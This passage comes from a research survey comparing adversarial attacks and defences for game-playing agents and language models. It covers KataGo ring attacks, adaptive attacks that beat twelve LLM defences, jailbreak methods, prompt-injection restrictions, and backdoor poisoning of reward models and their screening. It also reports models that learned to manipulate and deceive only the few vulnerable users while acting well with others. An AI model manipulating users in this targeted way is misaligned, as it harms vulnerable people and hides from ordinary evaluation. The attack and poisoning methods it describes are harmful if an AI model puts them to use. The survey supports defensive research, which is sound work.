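Flattery affected ChatGPT's users broadly, but a model can also learn to exploit errors that only a few users make. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

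If 2% of feedback were wrong at random, 96% of the signal would survive. Here the errors all came from users the model could recognize, so the feedback consistently rewarded the wrong behaviour for those users. The signs of vulnerability worked like a backdoor trigger that nobody had planted. An ordinary evaluation could easily miss the problem, as it could miss a planted backdoor, because the model behaves well with most people.

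The simulated users weren't trying to corrupt the model. Reinforcement learning found the flaws in their feedback without an attacker having to search for them, much as it finds flaws in a reward model. A simulation can't show how often real users reward manipulation.

### Whether noise tolerance is evidence of resistance to attack

Two experiments on Anthropic's data allow a fairly direct comparison between random errors and deliberate attacks. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random, and their reward models mostly kept their preferences. Rando and Tramèr corrupted only 0.5% of the labels and made a reward model favor harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret word. The model stayed accurate on ordinary prompts, so a test of noise tolerance would have missed the attack.

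Tolerance of random noise is therefore very weak evidence of resistance to a targeted attack. It is stronger evidence of resistance to an attacker who can't choose which comparisons to corrupt, or who only wants to make the model worse in general. Pathmanathan and colleagues gained much less from carefully choosing which comparisons to flip when they attacked all prompts than when they used a trigger.

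Honest mistakes can also reduce the number of labels an attacker has to flip. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 comparisons favour answer A over answer B. An attacker has to flip 400 of them to produce a tie. If 30% of the labels are already wrong at random, only about 660 favour A, and 160 flips are enough. The attacker needs 40% as many flips because the mistakes have cut A's lead to 40% of its original size.

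## Whether defences carry over

If agents and language models share a weakness, the same defences should help both and fail in similar ways. Researchers have largely found this for attacks on inputs. However, a game-playing agent could not use some of the defences that now look most promising for language models.

### Training agents against attacks

In adversarial training, an agent practises against an attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applies this to agents that find routes across a grid. In one episode under the gradient-sign attack, agents trained this way reached all four goals, compared with one for agents without this training.

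*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the damage from an attack builds up over an episode. During training, an attacker that is too strong can make the task impossible, so the agent has nothing to learn from, while one that is too weak leaves the agent vulnerable.

In 2020 Zhang and colleagues used a smoothness penalty instead. They added a term to the ordinary training loss that charges the agent for acting differently when its observation changes slightly:

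$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\kappa\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $B(s)$ is again the set of observations that the attacker may show in state $s$. Checking every observation in that set is impossible, so training either searches for a bad one with a few gradient steps or calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output could move.

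The penalty makes sense only if the same action is right for every observation in $B(s)$. That is true for faint changes to a Pong frame but not always for small changes to a prompt, so a developer can't simply penalize a language model for answering similar prompts differently.

According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), early defences of this kind failed against stronger attacks. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues responded by training the agent and a learned attacker in turn, keeping one fixed while the other improved. This makes agents more robust, but the attacker has to keep learning because the agent keeps changing. Li and colleagues still describe agents' vulnerability as broad and persistent.

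### Nine rounds of training in Go

Go should be easier to defend than text, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, KataGo plays far better than any human, and its developers knew to defend against the ring attack that Wang and colleagues had found. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

KataGo's developers had already tried one of these defences. From December 2022, they started a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) then trained that attacker further, until it beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536.

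Another attacker exploited a different flaw, getting KataGo to give away two stones that it could not win back because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, even though 64 are enough for superhuman play. The developers added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training, but another ring attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

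Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of attack and defence, which made attacks require more computing power but did not stop them. In each round, the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved program. With a modest amount of search, the program learned to beat nearly every attacker it had practised against, usually winning more than 95% of games. The final attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the program, still won 42% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

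The attackers from these rounds all used rings, which differed in size, position on the board and the stones inside them. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the versions. The program seems to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this design prevented KataGo from evaluating large rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker.

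That makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never see the positions that would correct its mistake. If they are right, the flaw comes partly from a kind of training mostly not used for chatbots, and the failure of similar defences in Go and in text would be weaker evidence of a common cause.

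Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. More efficient ways to find varied attacks might therefore make adversarial training work better.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four types. The table shows how often their adaptive attacks, tuned to each defence, succeeded.

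| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (three defences) | Extra wording marks trusted text, repeats the user's task or discourages harmful answers | Above 95% against all three |
| Training on attacks (three) | The model trains on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering (four) | A separate classifier looks for attacks in the text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
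| Secret checks (two) | The system runs a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95% against one; the other was about as easy to redirect as an undefended model |

Attacks from a standard collection of old ones had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defences and 2% against one of the trained models. KataGo similarly lost no games to the original ring attacker but many to a retrained one. In both fields, testing a system on old attacks gives almost no information about how it will do against new ones.

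Nasr and colleagues compare their results with research on image classifiers. In that research, training classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when every training step included a search for new attacks against the current model, and even then only to the kinds of attack included in the search.

The success rates are for attacks by a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. When attacking the filters, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an ordinary user would not see. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so a defence with a 71% attack success rate isn't necessarily better than one with 96%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, although filters flag more harmless text than the other defences do.

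Language model developers have also adopted the alternating approach. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training two language models against each other, one as attacker and one as defender. The table shows how often three standard attacks succeeded after this training. PAIR and TAP produce readable prompts, unlike GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the prompt.

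| Model | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | GCG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Self-RedTeam, an earlier defence | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Attacker and defender trained together | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |

The new defence was far better than the earlier one against readable prompts, which it was mainly designed to resist, but no better against suffixes. We would expect this from the comparison with image classifiers. The attack methods were run directly against each model, but nobody redesigned them to beat the new defence, so the test is fairly weak by Nasr and colleagues' standard.

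Robust reinforcement learning agents have long been trained with noise. A similar method also protects language models, but against damage to the model itself. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a fifth of the channels in some of a language model's layers, as a company might do to save money, nearly destroyed its ability to shop online. Adding noise inside the model during training, with less noise where the model was most sensitive, made it more robust to such changes. Wang and colleagues did not test the method on hostile prompts.

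### What has improved

In 2023 Gleave thought a moderately resourced attacker could probably exploit any capable system. By 2026 Gleave had become relatively optimistic that careful deployment could contain the worst misuse, according to the host's summary of the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The summary mentions models that reason before they answer, monitoring of that reasoning and of models' internal states, and the strong performance of OpenAI's and Anthropic's deployed safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

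The interview marked the launch of FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, which compares developers' safeguards against misuse. For Gemini and Grok, FAR.AI's automated methods could still find jailbreaks that worked across a whole subject, such as cybersecurity, for a few hundred dollars in usage fees. Biological risk was the main exception. Some companies now protect some subjects well, but that does not make their models resistant to attacks in general.

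This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat even Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, more than 90% of the time. Unlike a filter in a laboratory test, a company can respond to repeated attempts. Suppose its classifier catches half of an attacker's prompts and the company closes an account after three detections. The attacker then gets about six attempts per account on average, whereas GCG needs hundreds of thousands of trial runs. This protection fails if the attacker can open many accounts or download the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the program keeps updating while an attacker is learning to beat it.

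Several of these safeguards have no real counterpart in a game-playing agent. A classifier can block a chatbot's answer with little harm, but blocking a Go program's moves would make it lose the game. KataGo also produces no written reasoning to monitor, although someone could look for unusual activity inside its network. Gleave is enthusiastic about removing dangerous material from pretraining data. A chatbot can do most of its work without knowing how to make a weapon, but KataGo needs its knowledge of Go to play.

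Restricting what a model can do with untrusted text is another defence of this kind. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection with an attacker that keeps rewording its text until it gets past the defence. If a detector were trained on these attacks, the attacker could always reword the text again. The most robust defences in the test, CaMeL and ROPE, limit where each part of a tool call may come from instead of trying to recognize malicious text. For example, if a user asks for a report to be sent to a colleague, such a system might accept an address only from the user's request or contact list. It would then reject an address planted in a web page, however persuasive the page was.

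This works because some of the text comes from the user and some from strangers. A Go program can't divide its input this way, because it has to take all of its opponent's stones into account. The success of these restrictions supports the view that prompt injection exploits instruction-following, although the figures come from single runs. The restrictions don't help against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user.

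### Learning from corrupted comparisons

For corrupted feedback, the link between the two fields is more direct, because researchers have built defences for comparisons out of existing defences for rewards. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker inspects a finished dataset and changes a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons however they like, including by flipping labels or altering the record of the behaviour that people compared.

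Their method fits a reward model to the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that agree with it best, alternating between choosing which comparisons to keep and refitting the model. Unless the data cover every feature well, it then searches for a policy that does well under even the least favourable of the reward models that fit nearly as well. It finds the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm that already tolerates corrupted data.

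In the earlier question, 900 comparisons favour answer A and 100 favour B. If an attacker flips 50 of the labels for A, 850 favour A and 150 favour B. Dropping the 50 worst-fitting comparisons, all of them for B, leaves 850 and 100, so A's share is 89.5%, close to the 90% before the attack. Without an attack, the same step would leave 900 and 50 and make A look better than it is.

The guarantee limits how much reward the policy can lose, but it doesn't set a single safe level of corruption, because the limit rises with $\varepsilon$. If the honest data cover every feature well, the limit grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker assumptions, it grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ rate, reducing corruption from 1% to 0.01% lowers the limit by only about two thirds.

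The strongest version does have a threshold, $\xi\ge5\varepsilon$, where $\xi$ measures how much the compared behaviours differ in the feature that the data cover worst. If each episode has one step and features have length at most 1, the squared difference between two behaviours is at most 4. Because this is divided among $d$ features, $\xi$ can't exceed $4/d$. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 features in its final layer, so the theorem would apply only to corruption of at most 0.02%. Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack on a reward model corrupted 0.5%.

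A backdoor violates the theorem's assumption if honest annotators never use the secret word, because the honest data then don't cover that feature. Weaker versions of the theorem still limit the average loss in the original environment, but a model that misbehaves only when someone types the word can do well there. Mandal and colleagues also assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and they tested the method only in a simulated grid world.

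### Correcting the loss for random errors

If the errors are random, a developer can correct for them without identifying which labels are wrong. Suppose each label flips with probability $e$, and let $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ be the DPO loss when the label favours $y_c$. The method in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), called rDPO, replaces this loss with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)-e\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2e}$$

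rDPO changes the DPO loss so that, averaged over random label flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. If 30% of labels are flipped, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.75 and the opposite label a weight of −0.75. In experiments with added noise, rDPO did better than both ordinary DPO and a common heuristic that makes every label less certain. Its guarantee holds for any noise rate below 50%, but the developer has to know the rate.

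In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang and colleagues weaken that requirement. If $\Delta$ is the lead that the model gives to the answer marked as better, their loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed noise rate. In effect, the model learns to predict the noisy label, with an allowance for flips, so its own scores can stay closer to the truth. The same formula works for a reward model and for DPO.

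When the truly better answer leads by two points, the new loss with $\eta=0.3$ reduces the pull of a correct label from 0.12 to about 0.06, and the pull of a flipped label from 0.88 to about 0.12. If 30% of labels are flipped, the ordinary loss pulls the lead back toward 0.85 points, while the new loss still increases it slightly.

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the noise does no harm, but they assume that one answer in each pair is always truly better. If people really are split 60 to 40 and no labels are wrong, a developer who assumes 30% noise will train the model to predict a split of 75 to 25. The same assumption will make the model treat any majority above 70% as unanimous.

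Their theory also covers any random noise rate below 50%, but both methods assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. So neither works against a backdoor, where all the false labels are on prompts with the trigger.

### Certificates and false rewards in the context

An attacker who watches a model learn may choose each false example in response to its progress. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate limits on the damage such an attacker can do. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with probability $\varepsilon$, and the attacker picks that example from a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$. The attacker faces a Markov decision process in which the state is the learner's current parameters $\theta$ and the action is the next poisoned example $z$. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the damage at $\theta$, then for any function $\lambda$,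 the long-run average damage is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal{A}}\Bigl(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta')\bigr]-\lambda(\theta)\Bigr)$$

where $\theta'$ is the next set of parameters. The function $\lambda$ works like a value function, measuring how useful each position is to the attacker later on.

For example, suppose a learner keeps a running average $\theta$ of ratings, moving it a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each new rating. Honest ratings average 0, no rating can exceed 10, and the attacker wants the average as high as possible, so $\ell(\theta)=\theta$. Choosing $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/\eta$ makes $\theta$ cancel out of the formula, which leaves $10\varepsilon$. An attacker who supplies 5% of the ratings can raise the average by at most 0.5 in the long run, no matter how they time the false ratings.

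Bose and colleagues were motivated by the problem of training on feedback from untrusted users, but they worked out certificates only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers. Extending them to a chatbot's reward model is an unsolved problem. Like the certified bounds for long conversations, these certificates are still far from covering the attacks that matter most.

False rewards can also affect a model after training if it learns from them in its context. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies a transformer that chooses each action after reading a record of past actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed, but false rewards in the record can still mislead it. An ordinary agent doesn't have this weakness because it ignores rewards after training, but a language model that adjusts its behaviour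 to scores in its prompt might have it.

The defence is another form of adversarial training. In each practice task, a separate attacker learns to falsify some of the rewards, while the transformer learns to use the corrupted record to predict which action is truly best. In bandit problems with learned attackers, the transformer outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed to resist corruption. It also coped with attackers that adapt to its behaviour and with tasks that have several states. However, the defence has no guarantee, and training it requires a source of correct answers.

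| Method | Kind of corruption | Share that the guarantee tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, good coverage | Any change to the comparisons | At most a fifth of $\xi$, with a loss that grows almost in proportion |
| Mandal and colleagues, weaker coverage | Any change to the comparisons | No fixed share; the loss grows as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
| *Provably Robust DPO* | Random flips | Below 50%, at a known rate |
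| *Unbiased Alignment* | Random flips | Below 50%, if the developer doesn't underestimate the rate |
| Bose and colleagues | Examples chosen as the model learns | No fixed share; the limit on damage depends on the poisoning rate |
| Sasnauskas and colleagues | False rewards in the context | No guarantee |

### Screening the training data

A developer can also try to remove poisoned comparisons before training. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested methods that had worked for images on datasets in which 5% of the comparisons carried a backdoor. One method looks for examples that stand out in the network's last layer, but the poisoned comparisons didn't stand out from the clean ones. Another groups examples by their gradients. The groups made up mostly of poisoned comparisons contained only one to five comparisons each, so removing them would barely have helped.

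They also tried removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss, which resembles the trimming in Mandal and colleagues' method, but most of the poison stayed in the data. This is probably because comparisons with the same trigger and the same kind of false label are consistent with each other, so the model learns to fit them well.

Removing the 10% of the data with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison that the attacker had selected with a clean model, but it did poorly against random flips. Even the better result would leave about 2.2% of the remaining data poisoned. In the same researchers' experiments on Mistral, the model used in this test, poisoning 1% of the data this way had nearly three quarters of the effect of poisoning 4%.

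Checking labels against the content of the answers might work better, because a flipped safety comparison marks a harmful answer as the better one. But this check would also flag many honest labels. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model disagreed with 27% of the original labels, so it would disagree with about 73% of flipped ones. If 5% of labels were flipped, discarding every disagreement would remove 29% of the dataset and still leave 1.9% of the remainder poisoned. The check would also require a reward model that the attacker hadn't influenced.

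Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a more selective filter in *SAFER*. They broke a reward model's internal activity into about 16,000 simpler features and identified 32 that concerned safety. They used these to score each comparison by how much safer the preferred answer looked than the rejected one. Discarding the lowest-scoring comparisons improved the reward model's judgement of safety. But flipping the labels of the highest-scoring ones damaged that judgement while barely affecting ordinary chat, so an attacker could use the same scores to choose targets.
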